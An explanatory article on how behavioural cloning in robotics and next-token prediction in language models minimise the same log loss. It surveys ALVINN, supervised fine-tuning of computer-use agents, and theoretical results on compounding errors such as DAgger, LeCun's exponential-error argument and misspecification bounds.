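# Behavioural cloning and next-token prediction as forms of machine imitation

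## What are behavioural cloning and next-token prediction, and are they the same method?

Behavioural cloning and next-token prediction are two ways of training a machine on records of what people have done. In behavioural cloning, the records show someone performing a task, such as driving a van, and a computer program learns to choose the actions that person chose. In next-token prediction, the records are texts, and the program learns to continue them as their writers did. Behavioural cloning comes from robotics, while next-token prediction produces the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents. Researchers in the two fields used different terms for years, but both methods minimise the same quantity in training, and next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. The methods differ in the records they use and in the world on which the trained machine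 acts.

### Basic terms

A *demonstration* is a recording of someone doing a task, stored as a series of *states* (the situation at each step) and the *action* the person took in each. For a driving program, the state might be the current camera image and the action a steering angle. A whole run, from the first state to the last action, is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, written T or H. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. For one camera image, it might give 80 per cent to steering straight ahead, 15 per cent to steering slightly left, and the rest to sharper turns.

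The policies are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A driving network from 1990 had about 5,000 parameters, and a small language model today has 4 billion. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, changes it slightly in that direction, and repeats. This is called supervised learning when every example comes with the right output. In imitation, whatever the demonstrator did counts as the right output.

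In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, and training strengthens the actions that scored well. An imitation learner never sees the reward, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines its task as performing nearly as well as the demonstrator by that measure. Imitation is attractive because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is easy, but writing a formula that scores grasps is hard. It also spares the machine a long period of trial and error. In the paper's definition, the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad, so the training data may include a bad driver's habits as examples to copy.

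A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a string of tokens, its *context*, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, consists mostly of next-token prediction on human text.

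### A guessing game and a driving van

The idea of predicting text one symbol at a time predates machines that could do it well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon tested how well people could do it. A player guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learned the correct letter, guessed the second, and so on, with all the earlier text in view. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, the player guessed 89 correctly, or 69 per cent. The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways.

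Players guessed much better with more context. With no preceding letters, a player does best by always guessing a space, which is right about 18 per cent of the time. Shannon's player got 36 of 100 right at the first attempt when two preceding letters were known, and 80 when a hundred were known. Shannon used these scores to estimate the *entropy* of English, the average uncertainty about the next letter once the earlier ones are known. He estimated roughly one bit per letter when long stretches of context are taken into account, compared with 4.76 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. He also described the ideal player, "a machine or person" who ranks the possible next letters by their probability given what came before. A language model is such a machine, except that it ranks tokens instead of letters.

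Accounts of behavioural cloning usually begin with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than on a person's driving. Each scene was paired with the turn, calculated geometrically, that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau instead trained the network while a person drove, with the latest camera image as its input and the person's current steering direction as its target.

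Pomerleau immediately saw a problem with this. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning there from the edge, and a network that drifts slightly has not been trained to recover. The general problem is now called compounding error. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. In the version described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), the software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off centre. It also changed the steering direction for each shifted image. According to the 1990 paper, the new direction is the one that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

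A second difficulty was that on a long straight road, the network received hundreds of nearly identical images and began to lose what it had learned about bends. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced only fifteen at a time. In the 1991 version, he replaced the ten scenes on which the network already did best, plus five chosen at random so that a driver's momentary mistake would not stay in the store permanently. After about fifty rounds, or five minutes of a person driving at four miles an hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of twenty miles an hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

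ALVINN therefore counts as behavioural cloning only with a caveat, because fourteen of every fifteen training examples showed a steering direction that no driver had chosen. Pomerleau could add knowledge about driving that the demonstrations lacked because the geometry of a shifted camera is simple. Nobody has an equally simple rule for introducing a small error into a paragraph and computing the sentence that would correct it.

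### The two losses

Write s for a state, a for an action, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. Given N recorded pairs of state and action, the behavioural cloning loss is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The *log loss*, which many papers call cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's actual action, averaged over all recorded steps. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An action given probability 1 adds nothing to the total, one given 0.9 adds 0.105, and one given 0.1 adds 2.303. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

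Next-token prediction starts from a different-looking aim, which is to give high probability to whole texts. No model can list the probability of every possible text, but a basic rule of probability breaks the number into manageable parts. For a text made of the tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, following a context x,

P(text | x) = π(a₁ | x) × π(a₂ | x, a₁) × π(a₃ | x, a₁, a₂) × …

The equation holds for any distribution over texts. Suppose the text "She takes her coffee with" continues "milk and sugar". If a model gives "milk" a probability of 0.7, then "and" 0.2, then "sugar" 0.9, it gives the three words together 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum: 0.357 + 1.609 + 0.105 = 2.071 nats, which equals −log 0.126. Each term is minus the log of the probability of one token given everything before it.

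If we treat the prefix as the state s and the next token as the action a, each term of the next-token prediction loss is a term of the behavioural cloning loss.

| | Cloning a driver | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A recorded drive | A text |
| State | The camera image | The prefix: all tokens so far |
| Action | A steering direction | The next token |
| Transition to the next state | The van moves and the camera takes a new picture | The token joins the end of the prefix |
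| Policy | A network from images to steering probabilities | The language model |
| Loss at one step | Minus the log of the probability of the driver's action | Minus the log of the probability of the author's token |

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) formalises the connection between next-token prediction and behavioural cloning. It treats text as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps, where the next state depends on the current state and the action. Each state is a string of tokens, each action is a single token, and the transition appends that token to the string. The next-token objective is then behavioural cloning with log loss in this process.

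The loss is unaffected by the fact that a driver's trajectory depends on the road as well as the driver, while a text depends only on its author. The probability of a recorded drive is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for what followed each action. The world's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so in the logarithm they become constant terms that don't affect the minimisation. Minimising the cloning loss therefore finds the policy that makes the recorded drives as a whole most probable, even though the learner has no model of how the van moves. In text, the world's probabilities always equal 1, because adding a token to a prefix can have only one result.

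In some tasks, behavioural cloning and next-token prediction are plainly the same method. In *LM-GRASP*, Mezmaz and Danoy (2026) train a small language model to schedule 50 jobs on a line of 20 machines, using demonstrations from a search program that improves rough schedules. The model builds a schedule one job at a time, so the state is the order so far and the action is the next job. Each job is also a token, so the training can be called either imitation or language modelling. Mezmaz and Danoy write down the cloning loss and the next-token loss separately and note that they are equivalent.

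### The fork in the road

Cases where demonstrators disagree show most clearly what a policy learns from this loss. Suppose 100 drivers reach the same fork, and 70 go left and 30 go right. If a policy goes left with probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

At q = 0.7, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. A policy that gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1 has a loss about a quarter of a nat lower for each of the 70 drivers who went left. But its loss for each of the 30 who went right rises from 1.204 to 2.303 nats, which raises the average to 0.765. An even split gives 0.693. If a policy gives left a probability of 1, its loss is infinite as soon as one driver turns right. The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = 0.7.

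The policy with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the proportions among the drivers. The loss doesn't depend on which road is shorter or safer, so it is still lowest when the policy gives left a probability of 0.7, even if the left-hand road ends in a ploughed field. The remaining loss of 0.611 nats is the entropy of the drivers' choices, the same quantity Shannon estimated for English letters. No policy that sees only the fork can get below it, so it isn't a defect of training.

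The same numbers apply to a sentence. Suppose 100 texts contain the words "She takes her coffee with", and 70 continue with "milk" and 30 with "sugar". A language model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611 nats on the next word, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.765. The trained model estimates how often people write each word, not which one makes coffee taste better.

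Real data rarely contains a hundred visits to the same state. No two camera images match exactly, and a fifty-word prefix usually appears only once in the whole collection. The network therefore has to combine evidence from similar states, and how well it copies depends on whether it groups states as the demonstrators would. The counts at the fork are an ideal that training approaches where there are many examples.

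The log loss trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's proportions, but other versions of behavioural cloning do not. The most basic version, as Foster and colleagues present it, counts the steps at which the policy's choice differs from the demonstrator's. At the fork, a policy that always turns left makes 30 mistakes in 100. One that turns left at random 70 per cent of the time makes 42 on average, so this loss favours the majority choice. A policy that outputs a single steering angle and is trained on squared error does worse than either. If left is −30 degrees and right is +30, the angle that minimises its loss is the average, −12 degrees, which steers the car between the two roads.

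Pomerleau's network had 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. In its training target, activation was highest at the driver's direction and fell off smoothly on either side. This made learning easier, because slightly different pictures of a road required only slightly different outputs. Pomerleau suggested reading the activations as a probability distribution over directions. In that respect the design resembles one trained with the log loss, though the network did not use that loss in its modern form.

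A separate rule turns the distribution into behaviour, and it matters as much as the training. Pomerleau's program found the output unit with the highest activation and steered towards the centre of the hill of activation around it. If a policy gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3 at the fork, a rule that always takes the more probable action sends every van left, which no longer matches the drivers the policy copied. Mezmaz and Danoy instead let their model draw at random from its probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how often it picks less probable options. Language models generally offer the same setting. A chatbot that answers a question identically every time may have learned a wide range of answers, even though its rule selects only the most probable one.

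### Where text and driving differ

ALVINN's behaviour at real forks shows a difference between driving and text that the fork example leaves out. The 1988 paper reports that at a fork the network might output two widely separated directions, one for each road, and that the steering then often swung back and forth between them. The network worked from the current sensor readings, with no record of the direction it had chosen a moment earlier. A language model does not have this problem, because once it has written "milk", the word is part of the state and every later prediction takes it into account. Rohatgi and colleagues call a process of this kind accretive, meaning that the present state contains all the earlier states and actions. A camera image does not contain that history, so a cloned driver may need some added form of memory.

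The transitions differ too. A language model's developers know what follows each of its actions, since the token is added to the text, and they can run the model for thousands of steps without risk. A van's actions have less predictable and more dangerous results, since it may skid or meet another vehicle. In both cases, though, the machine trains in one mode and works in another. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes these modes for language models. During training, under teacher forcing, the model always predicts from the true prefix, even if its last prediction was poor. When it writes, it predicts from a prefix that includes its own earlier choices. Similarly, a driving model learns from situations a human driver reached, then has to act in situations its own driving has led to.

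Another difference between the two methods has narrowed. Tokens come from a finite list, whereas a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and for a long time robot policies needed their own losses. Several recent systems convert the movement into tokens. In *NAT* (2026), one network learns to turn a short stretch of robot motion into a sequence of tokens and back. That network is then frozen, and a transformer of the kind used for language learns from demonstrations with the standard next-token loss. The transformer takes in the robot's observations and outputs movement, much as a language model takes in a question and outputs an answer. Other systems use both kinds of loss. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) adds a log loss on action tokens to a flow-matching loss on continuous motion. Flow matching trains a network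 to turn random noise step by step into a demonstrated movement.

The two methods still draw their data from very different sources. ALVINN learned from one person over five minutes. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest open collection of expert video for desktop software, with about 10,000 tasks in 87 applications and some 55 hours of screen recording, or twenty seconds a task. A pretraining corpus contains the work of millions of authors. The number of people behind the data affects what the copied distribution represents. A 70–30 split between left and right describes a habit if it comes from one driver, but may describe nobody if it comes from a crowd, since 70 people might always go left and 30 always go right. A photograph of a fork in the road reveals little about the driver, but a text prefix often shows what sort of author is writing, so a model with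 enough context can follow that author's proportions instead of the crowd's.

Finally, a token may not really be an action. Each steering angle in ALVINN's data recorded what a driver did at that moment. A sentence in a published article, by contrast, may be the fifth attempt, and its author may have written the ending first, looked up a figure or cut a paragraph, none of which the reader sees. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a thought process whose steps are mostly missing from the training data, and proposes having a model infer those steps and then train on them as well. Next-token prediction treats the finished text as though its author had produced it from left to right, one token at a time, without revision. This works mathematically because any distribution over texts can be factorised in that order, but it is a false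 description of how people write. A pretrained model is therefore better described as imitating texts than as imitating the activity of writing them.

Nayak and colleagues, by contrast, used software that logged every click, drag, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond while experts worked. It also kept the video between clicks, including the cursor's movements towards a button. A document recorded this way would include the writer's deletions, which almost all pretraining text lacks.

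### Supervised fine-tuning as cloning in the literal sense

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both pretraining and the stage after it as imitation learning, and argues for methods that infer a reward from the examples. The description fits pretraining only loosely. For example, a reporter who filed a story in 1998 was not demonstrating anything to a machine, and no one chose the story as a model of how to behave.

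The term "behavioural cloning" applies to *supervised fine-tuning* without being stretched. Developers train a pretrained model further, with the same loss, on a much smaller set of chosen answers. A person or another model writes each answer as an example for the trained model to copy. The state is the request and the answer so far, and the action is the next token of the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training agents, says "Supervised fine-tuning is imitation" and describes the method as raising the probability, for each example, of the token the expert actually wrote, which is the cloning loss in words. A person may still draft and revise an answer, so the earlier reservation about edited text still partly applies.

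This difference disappears for agents that operate software, because their demonstrations are records of actions. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), a program rewrites each recorded mouse or keyboard command as a short line of structured text and pairs it with the screen image on which the command acted. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these pairs then teaches a language model to use a desktop computer. A single click spans several tokens, but the loss is the same whether it is computed per command or per token. If the model gives the three tokens of a command probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.6, the command has probability 0.54, and the three token losses add up to −log 0.54. The same training can therefore be described as behavioural cloning of commands or as fine-tuning on tokens. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) calls its fine-tuning behavioural cloning and defines the loss as minus the log-probability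 of each action given each observation, summed over a teacher's recorded runs.

However, someone has to decide how much of a demonstration to copy, and Ishmam and Marino (2026) measure the effect of that choice in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*. Their agents are small language models that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering a list of groceries from a shop and reporting the confirmation codes. At each step the agent reads a text description of the current page and writes a response in five parts: some free reasoning, a numbered plan, the number of the current step in the plan, a note for later use, and one command, such as clicking on item 15. Only the command is sent to the browser. The demonstrator is a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which completes 70.9 per cent of the tasks on the version of the test websites used for training.

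Without training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 completes 1.0 per cent of those tasks. It completes 9.7 per cent after cloning only the teacher's commands, and 29.8 per cent after cloning the entire response, including the reasoning and notes. Two other small models improve similarly, from 12.3 to 25.2 per cent and from 19.4 to 29.4 per cent.

Ishmam and Marino's account of how the agent works suggests a reason. Descriptions of web pages are long, so the surrounding software discards all but the latest one, and only the agent's earlier responses carry over from step to step. A model that has learned where to click but not what to write down therefore reaches the next page with a poor record of what it was doing, much as ALVINN did with each new image of the fork. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of practice at reasoning before a click, and both may contribute.

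Web browsing also involves both kinds of transition. While the language model writes a response, each token is added to the text. After it sends a command, what it sees next depends on the website, just as what the van sees next depends on its surroundings.

Few developers rely on behavioural cloning alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes a common sequence for training agents that operate computers. Behavioural cloning from human demonstrations or scripted runs comes first, and reinforcement learning follows, largely because cloned agents do poorly on long tasks that require exploration and recovery from mistakes. The order is hard to reverse because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, and a model that has never seen the required format for a command will not produce it by chance.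 The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed fine-tuning on examples before it produced anything well-formed enough to score.

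## Do copying errors grow when the machine acts on its own output?

Pomerleau foresaw that a cloned driver could drift into situations its demonstrations never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. How much damage this compounding error does depends on the task and the network. When a task has a finite set of actions, the damage grows at worst with the square of the run's length, and for some robots it grows exponentially. But if the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly and is trained with the log loss, a longer run need not be any more likely to fail. Real language models meet that condition only approximately, so researchers still argue about how much the problem matters for them.

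### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a car is off the road and 0 if it is on the road. Let ε be how often the learner would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The learner's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

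1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert would have reached.
2. Let εₜ be the learner's error rate at step t, on the expert's states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is then at most εₜ.
3. After that mistake, the learner may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and its low error rate there guarantees nothing. At worst it pays a cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 in all.
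4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of εₜ × (T − t + 1) over all steps. Each bracket is at most T, and the εₜ add up to εT because ε is their average. The total is at most εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be εT = 0.1. Doubling T doubles this figure but quadruples the bound. The cost of a run cannot exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once T passes 1/ε, which here is 1,000 steps.

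Some tasks reach the bound. *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides by Sokolov (2018), describes one with three states. The expert makes a choice in the first state, then moves to the second and stays there for the rest of the run. The learner copies the expert perfectly in the second state but has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly in the first. A wrong choice sends it to the third state, which appears in no demonstration, and it acts wrongly there until the end. Only one in a hundred of the expert's steps takes place in the first state, so the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But one run in ten contains 100 mistakes, so the average is 10 mistakes per run.

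In Sokolov's other example, the learner predicts a series of binary digits that should all be the same. It copies the previous digit, with a 0.001 chance of flipping it. In training the previous digit is always correct, so the learner is wrong one time in a thousand. When it works from its own output, a single flip makes every later digit wrong until another flip undoes it. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong digits is about 4.7.

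### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Mistakes do so much damage in both examples because the learner has not been shown how to recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) that provides this training. It begins with ordinary behavioural cloning. The trained policy then performs the task itself, and for every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there. If the policy lets a car drift towards the verge, the expert's label is a turn back towards the road. These labelled states are added to the original demonstrations, a new policy is trained on the whole collection, and the process repeats. At the end, the developers keep whichever policy performed best on separate test runs.

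The expert can also take control part of the time in the early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues often got the best results from the simplest version, in which the expert is in control only in the first round.

DAgger replaces εT² with a bound of uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the states visited across all the rounds, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can always get back into lane within three steps, u is about 3 however long the journey, and with ε = 0.001 the main term for 100 steps is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, there is no recovery for DAgger to teach, so u is close to T and the bound is quadratic in T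 again.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a 3D racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both. Its main drawback is the amount of expert time it requires, since the number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to T. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose without further human driving, because the corrections could be calculated from geometry. For text, applying DAgger faithfully would require people to read a model's flawed drafts and write the next token for each one, which nobody could do on the scale of a pretraining corpus.

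### LeCun's argument about language models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun applied a related argument to language models in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Suppose each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

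Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates from the formula that if e is 1 per cent, half of all answers contain a fatal error by about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph. If e is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 700 tokens to reach that proportion.

Despite its reputation, the formula contains no compounding in Ross and Bagnell's sense, because it assumes the same error rate at every token, regardless of earlier mistakes. With e = 0.001 and n = 100, the chance of at least one error is 9.5 per cent, slightly less than the 10 per cent obtained by adding up the risks. The formula gives alarming results because it treats any single error as fatal to the whole answer. The argument therefore depends on whether errors occur independently at a constant rate, and on whether a model can repair them.

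In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The assumption matters because the same average error rate can leave very different shares of answers free of errors. If 0.1 per cent of tokens are wrong and the errors are independent, only about 37 per cent of 1,000-token answers contain no errors. The errors could instead all fall in one answer out of every hundred, perhaps on a subject the model handles badly, with a tenth of that answer's tokens wrong. The average would still be 0.1 per cent, but 99 per cent of answers would contain no errors. Some questions are much harder for language models than others, so a single value of e for all text describes the models poorly.

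The assumption that errors are permanent is even more important. Miranda contrasts LeCun's formula with a model in which a text that goes off track has some chance of returning at each step. Suppose a text on track has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each token, and a text off track has a 10 per cent chance of returning. In the long run, the text is on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 91 per cent of the time. Under LeCun's formula with the same 1 per cent error rate, fewer than one text in 20,000 would still be correct after 1,000 tokens.

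A text can also be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true, as a participant argues in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. For example, a proof can contain an oddly worded sentence and still be valid.

There is direct evidence that models can repair some errors. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to go back and replace tokens it had recently written. Ordinary generation chooses each token from the text before it. Their method chooses the token again once the next one is known, which makes the prediction easier. They swapped some neighbouring tokens in the training text so that the model practised predicting a token after seeing the one that follows it. Scores on common reasoning and coding benchmarks rose by 5 to 10 per cent in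 relative terms. This modest gain required only a short period of further training and a new sampling rule.

Models can also correct errors without erasing them. A model that has written a wrong intermediate result can detect the contradiction two lines later, mark the error and redo the step, so the final answer can still be right. A program that checks the work makes this more reliable. Suppose a task has ten parts, and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. Without checking, it completes all ten in 11 per cent of runs. If a checker catches every error and allows three attempts at each part, and if the attempts fail independently, the chance of completing a part rises to 99.2 per cent and the chance of completing all ten to 92 per cent. LeCun's formula still applies to the parts, but with an error rate of 0.8 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

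Long runs by software agents are hard to reconcile with the pessimistic reading. An agent has even odds of getting through 10,000 tokens only if the chance of a fatal error is below 0.007 per cent per token. Agents now regularly finish programming jobs that take far more tokens than that, despite many visible mistakes and failed tests along the way, so most of their errors can't be fatal. But success on long tasks doesn't show how the remaining failures depend on length, which a proper test of the formula would have to measure. Miranda proposes having a model write proofs that a program can check, plotting success against length, and seeing whether the constant-risk model or the one with recovery fits the curve better. The post reports no results from this experiment.

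### When length does no harm

Ross and Bagnell's bound shows how bad the consequences of a given error rate could be, but not what error rate a learner will have after seeing a certain number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues studied this question in 2024 and found that behavioural cloning with the log loss can avoid compounding errors entirely if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert.

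Their argument starts from the fact that minimising the log loss makes the recorded texts as a whole most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Well-established theory describes how quickly it closes in on the true distribution. The theory measures the gap by the *Hellinger distance* D between two distributions P and Q over whole texts:

D² = Σ (√P(text) − √Q(text))²

The sum runs over all possible texts. D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no texts in common. In the version of the result that Rohatgi and colleagues restate, a learner that chooses among M possible models after seeing n demonstrations has

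D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. If a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a whole text, the learner's average score is at most D below the expert's.

The formula does not include the horizon. With a million possible models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037 and D at most 0.061. The learner's average score is then within 0.061 of the expert's, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. This holds only if the number of possible models does not grow with the length of the text, a condition met by a network that uses the same parameters at every position. In the experiments of Foster and colleagues, which included Atari games, the learner's shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the horizon grew.

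Sokolov's three-state task shows that this doesn't contradict the quadratic bound. Suppose the learner has seen enough demonstrations to leave a 10 per cent chance of a wrong first choice. Averaged over a run of 100 steps, that is an error rate of 0.001. Over 1,000 steps it is 0.0001, because the first choice is a smaller share of the run. One run in ten fails in either case. A longer run has more steps to lose, so the total cost still rises in proportion to T, but not to T². It grows quadratically only if ε stays fixed as T increases, which in this task would require the learner to get worse at the first choice in longer runs.

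### When no setting of the network fits the expert

The guarantee depends on the model being able to match the expert exactly, and real models usually can't. A small model may lack the capacity to represent everything people write. A driving policy that sees only the current image can't copy a driver who remembers the last junction. Researchers call this misspecification. To measure its effect, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best one the network could represent. If the best model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is D²_best, they ask for the smallest factor C such that, with enough data,

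D²_trained ≤ C × D²_best

If C stays constant as texts get longer, errors do not amplify. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that standard next-token prediction can require a C that grows in proportion to the horizon H, and that in the worst case no finite C is enough. They also give a more robust version of the log loss that keeps C roughly proportional to H. No training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better than that on every task, including the objectives used in interactive methods like DAgger. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 and H is 1,000, a C equal to H allows the trained model a squared distance of up to 0.1.

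The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. A method called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C by comparing candidate models with one another on whole texts, but it requires a search that is impractical for networks of any size. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can bring C close to a constant, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

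Jiang, Zhang and colleagues use a very small example to show how log loss goes wrong in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026). Each text consists of H binary digits and follows one of two contexts. After the common context, each digit is a fair coin flip. After the rare one, which has probability 1/H, every digit is a one. The model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and affects both contexts. In the rare context, the model writes a one with probability σ(θ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.73 at θ = 1. In the common context, the probability is σ(θ/√H), which rises only from 0.5 to 0.525 when H = 100.

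At θ = 0 the model is perfect in the common context but fails in the rare one. No setting works well in the rare context, since even a 0.73 probability of a one at each digit almost never produces a hundred ones in a row. A sensible learner would therefore choose θ = 0 and accept failure on one text in a hundred. Minimising log loss leads to the opposite choice, as the figures for H = 100 show.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
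|---|---|---|
| Log loss of a rare text, in nats | 69.3 | 31.3 |
| Log loss of a common text, in nats | 69.31 | 69.44 |
| Average over all texts, in nats | 69.31 | 69.06 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Moving θ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss on each rare text by 38 nats, because the penalty for a bad prediction adds up over a hundred digits. This reduction outweighs the small increases on the 99 common texts. However, the change barely improves the texts the model produces in the rare context, and it biases every text in the common one. The harm relative to the best setting grows with length. At H = 10,000, the squared distance is 0.0002 at θ = 0 and about 0.062 at θ = 1, roughly 300 times as much.

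The model in this example computes the probability of each digit without using the digits before it, so an early mistake cannot cause later ones. More data or a better optimiser would not help. A long text can therefore come out badly even when no early mistake has caused later ones, and a drop in quality with length does not by itself prove that mistakes are compounding.

Jiang and colleagues also study how far a fast algorithm can reduce the factor C if it must return a model from the original class. Their method gives less weight to the few exceptional texts that would otherwise dominate training, and reduces C from order H to order √H. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that means a factor of order 100 instead of 10,000. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, they prove that no fast algorithm of this kind can do substantially better in general. The proofs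 cover simple models that write binary digits, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters with which to treat rare and common contexts differently. The square root is therefore best read as a limit on what training can guarantee, not as a prediction of how any particular chatbot will behave.

Hellinger distance also treats all discrepancies alike, though some mistakes matter much more than others. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that a robot whose body or sensors differ from a person's is bound to make some mistakes. It can't learn from demonstrations alone which mistakes are serious, so it has to find out by trying its actions in the world.

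### Why robots can do worse

The discussion so far has covered actions chosen from a finite list, where a learner can match the expert exactly. A robot arm's continuous movement always differs at least slightly from the one it copies. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) prove that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physical system is stable.

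A learner's reactions to its own errors can destabilise a system that would be stable if left alone. Suppose a machine's distance from its proper path shrinks by a tenth at every step without intervention, so that a deviation x becomes 0.9x. The expert never strays or makes a correction, so every demonstration shows a deviation of zero and an action of zero. A learner that responds to a deviation x by pushing a further 0.2x in the same direction fits those demonstrations perfectly, because 0.2 × 0 = 0. Once it is slightly off the path, though, x becomes 0.9x + 0.2x = 1.1x at each step. After 100 steps, an initial deviation of one millimetre has grown to almost 14 metres. The demonstrations could not have revealed this fault, because they contained no deviations.

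For stable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem covers learners that produce smooth policies based only on the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. More elaborate policies can sometimes avoid compounding errors. If the system is itself unstable, like a pole balanced on a fingertip, no learner that has only the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth on every such task. But the same paper proves that plain behavioural cloning avoids compounding errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

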